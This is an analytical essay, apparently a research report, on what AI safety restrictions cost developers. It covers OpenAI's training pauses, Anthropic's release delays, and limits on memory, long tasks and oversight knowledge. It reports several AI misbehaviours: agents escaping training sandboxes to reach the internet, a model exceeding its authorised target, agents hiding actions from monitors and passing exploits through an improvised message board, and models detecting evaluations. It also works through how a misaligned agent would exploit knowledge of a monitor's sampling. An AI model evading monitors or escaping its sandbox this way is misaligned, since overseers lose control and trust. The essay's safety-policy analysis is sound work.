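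During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its training environments. After the Hugging Face incident, it had kept only a few outside connections, such as those for logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found ways to get some internet access through almost all of these connections. OpenAI patched the flaws and decided to train its frontier models without any internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

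The ban on internet access has no end date. It prevents a model in training from practising on live websites, which is a drawback for a product that customers use to browse and fill in forms. Saved copies of websites could replace some of that practice, but OpenAI has not said how much performance it expects to lose.

OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume training, and it told the public on 23 October, three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a reason to want an outside check. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified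 the fixes.

OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra went on sale in the same period with a much narrower restriction. OpenAI kept the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company began the release with a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to reach all paying ChatGPT users within days. Most customers don't need an AI that can attack computer systems, so OpenAI could collect nearly all the revenue from Astra while withholding the abilities it considered most dangerous.

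OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a new test based on the Hugging Face incident, whereas an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so 48% of the time without production safeguards. That evidently didn't guarantee a good result for the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not go on sale. According to KTVU, OpenAI halted its rollout on 28 September after the company's researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

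OpenAI had planned that release for October, and the next version launched on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better flagship. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue a somewhat better model would have earned in those weeks. By OpenAI's own figures, the November version scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

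### Anthropic's dropped promise and its delays

Anthropic used to promise that it would slow or stop development, whatever its rivals did, if it could not give enough assurance that the risks were acceptable. In February 2026 it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of nine criticisms of the company, which the newsletter writer thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic later offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of the company, dismissed the offer in *Same Song, New Ticker* as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

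In the same month that it dropped the promise, Anthropic began holding back a finished model. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) relays the reply to Calvin from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic had finished training a model of its top class, Mythos, by February, but the safeguards against cyberattacks weren't ready. It gave the model only to a few partners, who used it to strengthen their defences, and released it to the public in June. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, also puts the delay at four months.

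Amodei estimated that the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months is about the average lag of the best open-weight models behind the best closed ones, so this was a serious commercial sacrifice, but only in public sales. Anthropic could continue its own research while it delayed the release, so selling its second-best model for four months did not put it four months behind in building the next one.

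The estimate also comes from a chief executive defending his company's reputation. Thezvi, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees that the decisions on Amodei's list came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. An early release of a model that might help customers break into computer systems, for example, could also have been bad for business.

On 30 November Amodei announced broader restraints. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. The delay moves the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic paused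 the general release of new frontier models and moved technical staff to safety and security work. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop future ones. Amodei called the delays costly.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimated how long these steps would delay dangerous capabilities, using the project's model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. In that model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect seems to be so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. The delay probably doesn't set back the company's commercial progress by much more.

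The 14-day wait affects the pace of research more, though it sounds smaller, because it limits what a new model can do inside the laboratory, where long unsupervised work is most valuable. Lifland projects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, the wait would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

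Tech Trenches fairly objects that outsiders can't check either measure. Only Anthropic knew the original date for pretraining and will decide which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. Anthropic had also told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed a pretraining run by more than a month, so part of the November announcement wasn't new. Tech Trenches concedes that the delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

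The commercial damage is hard to find in public figures. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so customers had new products throughout. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although the company was joining a stock index that day, which forces some funds to buy. But OpenAI launched a new model during the delay, on 17 November, and claimed, based on its own comparison, that it beat Claude Fable 5.2 on professional work at about 5% of the cost. If that is roughly right, a rival was undercutting Anthropic's current model while Anthropic delayed its next one.

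Amodei defends acting alone with what he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that once a few have done so, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, may be an example, since the White House accord of September 2026 recommended similar steps across the industry. But admitting evaluators is easier to copy than a delay, because it doesn't make a product less useful or later to market.

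### Rules for everyone

A law could remove the disadvantage a developer faces when it restricts its systems alone, but the laws that affect these capabilities require little. California's companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. New York has required companion services since November 2025 to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. China's internet regulator proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use in its draft rules on human-like AI services, and the final rules took effect in July 2026.

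A reminder doesn't end the conversation or erase the memory. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly to keep lonely or young people from becoming dependent on a chatbot, so they aren't relevant to an agent that moves a billing database overnight.

Amodei has proposed rules that would cover that kind of agent, or at least the versions used inside AI laboratories. He wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland welcomes the proposal but would prefer a longer wait, since he estimates that this one would delay fully automated AI research by only about two months. He also argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

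Calvin is suspicious of Anthropic's role in writing such laws. He objects that a draft bill the company shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Companies can support a common rule both because it binds their rivals and because it replaces a stricter one.

### Whether restrictions last

The pauses that followed incidents ended quickly, but this is poor evidence that competition weakens restrictions, because companies announced most of them as temporary, to last until they had repaired a particular fault. A short pause might mean that the repair was easy or that the developer set a low standard for resuming, and outsiders can rarely tell which. Competition could have influenced that standard without anyone saying so.

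OpenAI also twice replaced a broad pause with a narrower measure that outlasted it. It replaced the pause on the long-running model with a permanent monitor, and the September pause with a ban on internet access in training.

Standing restrictions are a better test, and their record is mixed. Anthropic has dropped the broadest one, its promise to stop alone if necessary. OpenAI's limits on Astra's cyber abilities and on internet access during training are narrow, and it introduced them with no end date. This roughly matches the two-developer game in the previous section, where a developer can keep a restriction alone only if it gives up little by doing so. But the narrow restrictions are only a few months old, and they may not last either.

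Whether a restriction lasts seems to depend less on how narrow it is than on whether customers notice it. Microsoft's cap affected a minority of conversations, and the company began relaxing it within four days. Few customers would notice that OpenAI trains its models offline.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, a valuable product, for four months to prevent misuse is the strongest evidence that developers sometimes act before something has gone wrong. But the danger was concrete, and Anthropic could expect to release the model once the safeguards worked. It would be much harder to persuade a company to withhold lasting memory for years because it might help some future model to scheme.

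No developer in this record withheld oversight knowledge or lasting memory to make deception less likely. Anthropic delayed Mythos and OpenAI limited Astra because of what people might do with the models. The memory delays in Europe were about complying with the law. The training pauses, the ban on internet access in training, and the holds on the long-running model and GPT-6.1 Astra were responses to what models had done, but they were meant to stop models from acting outside their authorised limits. The cases therefore provide some evidence of how much delay a developer will accept, but very little about whether it would permanently give up one of these capabilities.

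| Case | What the developer restricted | Why | How long | What it gave up | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Bing Chat, February 2023 | Turns per conversation and per day | Bad replies in long chats | Limits quadrupled in 36 days | Long chats that some users wanted | Engineering progress and user requests |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT memory in Europe, 2024 and 2025 | Launch of the feature | Local rules | Temporary | Use by European customers | OpenAI extended the feature |
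| Anthropic, promise to pause alone | Its own freedom to continue | Unacceptable risk | Until February 2026 | Nothing unless the promise came due | Anthropic rewrote its policy |
| Anthropic, Mythos, 2026 | Public release | Cyber safeguards not ready | Four months | Part of a lead of several months | Safeguards ready in June |
| OpenAI, long-running model, 2026 | Internal use | Unwanted actions by the model | Not published | Research use | New monitoring, then limited access |
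| OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2026 | Parts of reinforcement learning | Break-ins by their own models | Two weeks at OpenAI, several at Anthropic | Training time | Developers resumed training |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Full cyber abilities | Danger of cyberattacks | No end date | Sales of those abilities | Nothing so far |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of frontier models | A model reached the internet | 11 days | Training time, and computing for repairs | Repairs and new security tests |
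| OpenAI, October 2026 | Internet access in frontier training | Same incident | No end date | Practice on live websites | Nothing so far |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Public release | Unauthorised behaviour in the model | Replacement arrived two and a half to seven weeks late | Some extra revenue | Launch of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Start of pretraining, general release of new models, research use for 14 days | Higher safety standard, no incident | At least six weeks for pretraining | Delays that Amodei called costly | Pretraining due to start in January |

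## Which restrictions cost least for the safety they buy

Developers have tended to keep the restrictions that customers hardly notice. A restriction with small drawbacks is therefore likely to last, but that doesn't show how much safety it adds. The table compares eight restrictions, roughly from the smallest drawbacks to the largest. Nobody seems to have tested them against one another, so their order is a judgement, as is every entry without a number.

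| Restriction | Usefulness lost | Unilateral cost | Can customers put it back? | Failure it hampers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave details of tests and monitors out of prompts and training data | Almost none for customers, a lot for agents that do safety research | Very small | Hardly, since they don't know the details, but the model may guess some | Evading monitors, faking good behaviour | Fair on cost, weak on benefit |
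| No shared memory between customers | Too small to detect today | Very small now, perhaps large later | Hardly, across companies | One bad lesson reaching many copies | Weak on cost, fair on the spread of errors |
| User memory kept to one project and readable by the user | Small, as users repeat some preferences | Small | Easily, by copying notes | A bad belief that lasts unnoticed | Indirect |
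| Check-ins during long runs | Reviewers' time | Small for products, larger in research | Easily, by approving without reading | Harm that builds up over many steps | Fair |
| Short training episodes | Unknown for commercial models | Possibly large | No, if the weights are closed | Cheating over several steps, long-term goals | Good in small tests, none at scale |
| No user memory at all | 7–15% fewer hard coding tasks solved, unmeasured for consumers | Moderate to large | Mostly, by pasting in a file | A bad belief that lasts | Fair for coding, weak for consumers |
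| No working context | 4–15% of correct answers from hiding a budget count alone | Very large | Easily for dates and rules, less so for tools | Little, beyond making the agent less able | Good |
| No long tasks | 53% of the value in one invented example | Large, and largest inside laboratories | Partly, by splitting the job | Long plans that nobody observes | Fair, but it dates quickly |

The best estimate of how much capability a model loses when oversight knowledge is filtered out of its training data comes from a much broader filter. *Alignment Pretraining* removed most text about AI, 9.3% of the main training data, and replaced it with more of the remaining text. The filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven benchmarks, compared with 0.49 for a model trained on everything. The largest drop, from 0.33 to 0.28, was on a test of how well models handle individual characters, which has little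 to do with AI, so chance probably played a part. The study trained only one model of each kind, so it couldn't measure how much scores vary between runs.

A filter for descriptions of tests and monitors would remove far less text. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, an online essay, argues that such writing is a tiny fraction of the good data and that developers should accept the loss. In a related experiment, Anthropic filtered harmful information out of training data and reduced a model's harmful knowledge without otherwise degrading its abilities. But general benchmarks would miss most of the damage that filtering out descriptions of tests and monitors would do to AI safety research.

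Short training episodes are the hardest restriction to rank. Farquhar and colleagues got better work from a model trained one step at a time when the reward was easy to cheat, but nobody has measured how much performance a commercial model would lose. If the loss were a few per cent, short episodes might offer the most safety for the performance lost of any restriction in the table, because they change what training teaches a model to aim for.

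For user memory, a limit seems a better trade-off than a ban. A readable memory confined to one project keeps much of what users value and stops a bad entry from affecting other projects. The safety gained by banning memory is also easy to overestimate. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examines whether ordinary, harmless memories lead an agent to break more safety rules as they accumulate, for example because long routine work near passwords makes access to them seem normal. Agents without any memory also broke more rules as the series of tasks went on, so an increase in violations doesn't by itself show that memory is the cause.

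### Limiting autonomy, generality or intelligence

In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and his co-authors consider systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence the most difficult to control, and they describe research on limiting one of these properties at a time. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one domain but neither general nor autonomous. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. Even a self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would, in their view, pose a negligible risk of escaping control because it could do only one thing.

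Bengio and his co-authors discuss limiting a model's autonomy, generality or intelligence. Sandboxing limits autonomy by restricting the ways an agent can affect the outside world. Machine unlearning limits generality by suppressing a model's abilities in a dangerous field. It currently makes models safer but sacrifices some legitimate uses, and researchers have struggled to make it hard to reverse. Developers can limit intelligence by matching the system to the job, since people often ask chatbots for simple facts or summaries that don't need the best model. Bengio and his co-authors don't rank the three approaches, and they warn that the methods aren't always reliable or competitive in practice.

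In this scheme, check-ins and a ban on long tasks limit autonomy, and filtering out oversight knowledge makes a model slightly less general. None of the eight restrictions limits intelligence. Memory doesn't clearly fit the scheme, since a system could have all three properties during a session and remember nothing the next day.

Sandboxing may limit an agent's autonomy with less loss of usefulness than shortening its runs. The billing agent could work all night on a copy of the database, and the engineer could approve the switch to the live one in the morning. The customer would lose little, because the agent doesn't need the live database until the end. Sandboxing would be much more limiting for an agent whose job is to act on live systems, such as one that answers customers or keeps servers running.

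If serious harm requires self-knowledge, memory and long task horizons together, a developer that reliably removes one gains little safety by restricting the others. But every restriction sometimes fails, so a second one still helps. If two restrictions each fail one time in five, independently, both fail one time in 25.

### Why the costs don't add up

A developer can't estimate the cost of several restrictions by adding up the rows of the table, because agents use these capabilities together. Long task horizons, for instance, depend on memory, because long jobs run over several sessions that notes have to connect. RecentlyHeard's *Anthropic Says It Solved The Long-running AI Agent Problem* reports Anthropic's finding that a model like Opus 4.5, given a one-sentence request to build a copy of Anthropic's chat website, tended to attempt too much and run out of context halfway. The next session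 had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent might see that much of the work was finished and declare the whole job done. Anthropic's solution was to have one agent set up a log and each later session update it.

One wrong note can also ruin a long run. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes how Claude can review and correct its notes between sessions, and Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) recounts one of the tests, in the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude had to cross a mountain from west to east, but its notes wrongly placed a building at the western entrance on the eastern side. Whenever it left the building, it believed it had already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times and walked back to the previous town. After Claude checked its notes against the session log and corrected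 the mistake, it reached the city beyond the mountain in just under 2,000 steps. Each version of the notes was tested in only one run, but the model and the task were the same in both.

The cost of a restriction can depend on which others are used with it. Suppose a customer's short jobs are worth 40 a month and its long jobs 60, and an unrestricted agent finishes them all. Without notes, the agent still finishes the short jobs but only a third of the long ones. The developer can limit long work by refusing long jobs, or by splitting each one into sessions with a check-in between them, which costs 6 in reviewers' time. If it splits them and also withholds notes, the agent starts each session with no record of the previous one, and the long jobs fail.

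| | Agent keeps notes | Agent has no notes |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on long jobs | 100 | 60 |
| Developer refuses long jobs | 40 | 40 |
| Developer splits long jobs into sessions | 94 | 40 |

For a product worth 100 without restrictions, withholding notes lowers the value by 40 and refusing long jobs lowers it by 60. Imposing both also lowers it by 60, because a customer who can't submit long jobs loses nothing when the notes disappear. Splitting long jobs lowers the value by only 6 on its own, but withholding notes then lowers it by a further 54 instead of 40, for a total of 60. A developer that splits long jobs to get check-ins should therefore allow task notes.

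Withholding a capability can also appear to do little harm because another can substitute for it. For example, an agent can look up its past work in either a memory system or its old transcripts, so it can manage without one of them. A developer that tested each restriction separately might find that several barely reduce performance, then see a large drop after imposing them all at once.

Losing context can also make an agent less safe, as OpenAI found when its models forgot their instructions on long runs. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after compaction had dropped an instruction such as "confirm before acting".

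A developer could filter out oversight knowledge and bar memory from passing between customers today with little loss of usefulness. Ordinary jobs rely on neither, so the combined loss would be roughly the sum of two very small losses, which is closer to additive than for any other combination of restrictions.

### Whether cheap restrictions withhold anything that matters

The main objection to choosing the restrictions that least reduce a model's usefulness is that they may preserve usefulness because they withhold very little. If customers don't notice a restriction, perhaps it wouldn't hinder a deceptive model either, and any restriction strong enough to stop such a model would also spoil the product.

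This assumes that information is worth about as much to a deceptive model as to its users, which isn't always true. For example, not knowing when the health inspector will come hurts only restaurants that clean their kitchens just for inspections.

The same reasoning applies to monitors. Suppose a misaligned agent gains 1 from a forbidden action that nobody catches and loses 9 if someone does, and a monitor reads one action in five. If the agent can't tell which actions the monitor reads, a forbidden action is worth

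$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1,$$

so the agent behaves. If it learns which ones the monitor reads, it can break the rules the other four-fifths of the time at no risk. That information is worth a great deal to the agent and nothing to the engineer whose database it is moving. The deterrent works only if the agent believes that a monitor exists, which is another reason to be truthful about monitoring in general and withhold the details.

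#### What models can infer about oversight

A model may still infer what its developer withheld. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) summarises experiments by Needham and colleagues in which models distinguished tests from real use significantly better than chance, even after the researchers removed explicit signs of a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined represent the difference internally. For each model, a simple classifier trained on its internal activity rated a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also cites evidence that larger models are more aware of evaluations, so the problem will probably grow. It describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was aligned, because the model mentioned being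 tested so often that the results were unreliable.

Developers also can't count on a model's written reasoning to show what it has inferred. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes training a model to put a marker in its answers during evaluations and omit it in ordinary use. Before training, an editor removes every mention of evaluation from the reasoning in the training examples. If the training works as intended, the model acts on a distinction it never writes about.

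These findings weaken the case for withholding oversight knowledge to stop models from behaving well only on tests, because a model can recognise a test from the style of the prompt. They are much weaker evidence that a model can infer how a particular monitor works. An ordinary request doesn't reveal which logs the monitor reads or how suspicious an action must look to raise an alarm. An agent could learn some of this by trial and error, but it would risk being caught. Filtering therefore seems to give moderate protection against models evading monitors and little against them faking good behaviour during tests.

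*Alignment Pretraining* ranks filtering lower than the table does. Its models answered questions in which an AI had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Before any later training in good behaviour, the model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered data chose it 31% of the time. A third model, trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems that behave well, chose it 9% of the time. Adding these documents lowered average benchmark scores by two to four points, compared with about one for filtering, but improved behaviour far more.

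The researchers suggest that the filtered model did worse because it had read very little about AI systems that consider a harmful action and decide against it. They didn't test whether a model can evade a monitor it has never read about. A developer can withhold information about its monitors and also train the model on documents about well-behaved AI, since those documents needn't explain how the monitors work.

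#### What shared memory may become worth

Few products depend on shared memory today, so barring it would sacrifice little, but companies have begun to sell it within a single customer's organisation. Techzine's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Managed Agents* describes a store that several agents can use at once, where customers can make company-wide information read-only, see every change in a log, and restore earlier versions. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, a later feature reviews up to 100 past sessions and passes on what it finds about recurring errors and successful methods. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents* reports that customers can check the changes before they take effect, and that Anthropic intends the feature mainly for long-term work. A ban on sharing even within one company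 would remove something Anthropic already sells.

There is a clear commercial case for sharing. Reynar (2026), in *Agents everywhere, memory nowhere*, points out that a message changing a company's returns policy may never contain the words "return policy", so an agent that searches for the policy finds the old one. He writes for a company that sells workplace agents, so he has an interest in the argument. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) gives the more general reason that many agents face related problems and could avoid repeating one another's mistakes.

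Measurements don't yet support these hopes very well. *Routed Continual Learning* cites a benchmark of six series of tasks in which keeping earlier work in the context window beat dedicated memory systems overall. In *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, Bronsdon (2026) reports a test with facts that changed over time, in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 and an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

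Keeping memory within each company may also provide most of the value of sharing it between companies. Suppose 10,000 customers each meet the same software fault ten times, and an agent without memory takes an hour to work around it each time, for a total of 100,000 hours. Memory kept within each customer's account would cut this to 10,000 hours, a saving of 90%. Sharing memory between customers would cut it to one hour. A large customer would hardly notice the difference, but a small one that met the fault only once would not save that hour unless customers shared memory.

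The gain from sharing would grow if models learned continually after deployment. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that continual learning through weight updates may be closer than people commonly assume, and Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* introduces a start-up, Engram, that wants to build a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that continually learning agents will share one memory or even the same weight updates, because learning separately would be inefficient. A developer that barred sharing would have a model that learned from one customer at a time, while a rival's model learned from all its customers. Sharing would multiply the economic advantage that Seth Herd predicted in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*.

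The danger would grow too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites work showing that malicious content spreads more readily between agents that share a memory than between agents with separate memories. In another study it cites, biased judgements in stored records influenced later agents, and the researchers found no level of contamination low enough to be safe. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that few studies address who may read a memory, how to undo a change, or how to delete an entry securely. A harmful entry may also lie unused for weeks or months before it affects anything. Redwood Research still considers some countermeasures only a modest burden.

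The objection is therefore partly right about shared memory. Barring it takes little away from agents' usefulness now because they rarely use it, but the loss will become large at about the time the restriction becomes important. The restriction can also fail even if no customer helps agents get around it. *Routed Continual Learning* mentions separately launched agents that built a message board nobody had intended and used it to pass security exploits from one run to the next. A developer that wants to stop agents from sharing information has to control every place where they can all write, as well as the official memory.

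*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also implies a different order of priorities from the table, which ranks limits on sharing above readability. The paper treats the risks as much more severe when people can't read what an agent has learned and when nothing limits how far the agent can drift from the version its developer tested. Sharing increases the risk from an unreadable memory. On this view, a readable store that all of a company's agents use could be safer than weight updates that affect a single user. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates the concern about weights with a coding assistant that updates itself whenever a user accepts or rejects a suggestion, and after six months is no longer the model its developer evaluated.

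The essay's order seems better suited to models that learn after deployment, and the table's order to today's products, whose memory is nearly always stored text. Even readable memory has a disadvantage, because an agent whose lessons are all in text files could copy those files to start another agent like itself without having to steal the weights.

Learning after deployment would also weaken the filtering of oversight knowledge. An agent could discover on the job what its developer had left out of the training data, and a shared memory would pass one copy's discovery about a monitor to all the others. The developer can filter lessons stored as text, but if the agent stores them in its weights, the developer can at best filter what the agent sees. The effectiveness of filtering, which has the smallest downside of the restrictions in the table, therefore depends on how developers build memory.

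According to the essay, companies are somewhat unlikely to offer agents with unreadable and unlimited learning to the public. In its view, they would probably use such agents mainly internally and with trusted partners, unless open models that learn this way become much more capable than the restricted ones. If a company used them internally, the agents with the least readable memories would be working closest to its own monitors.
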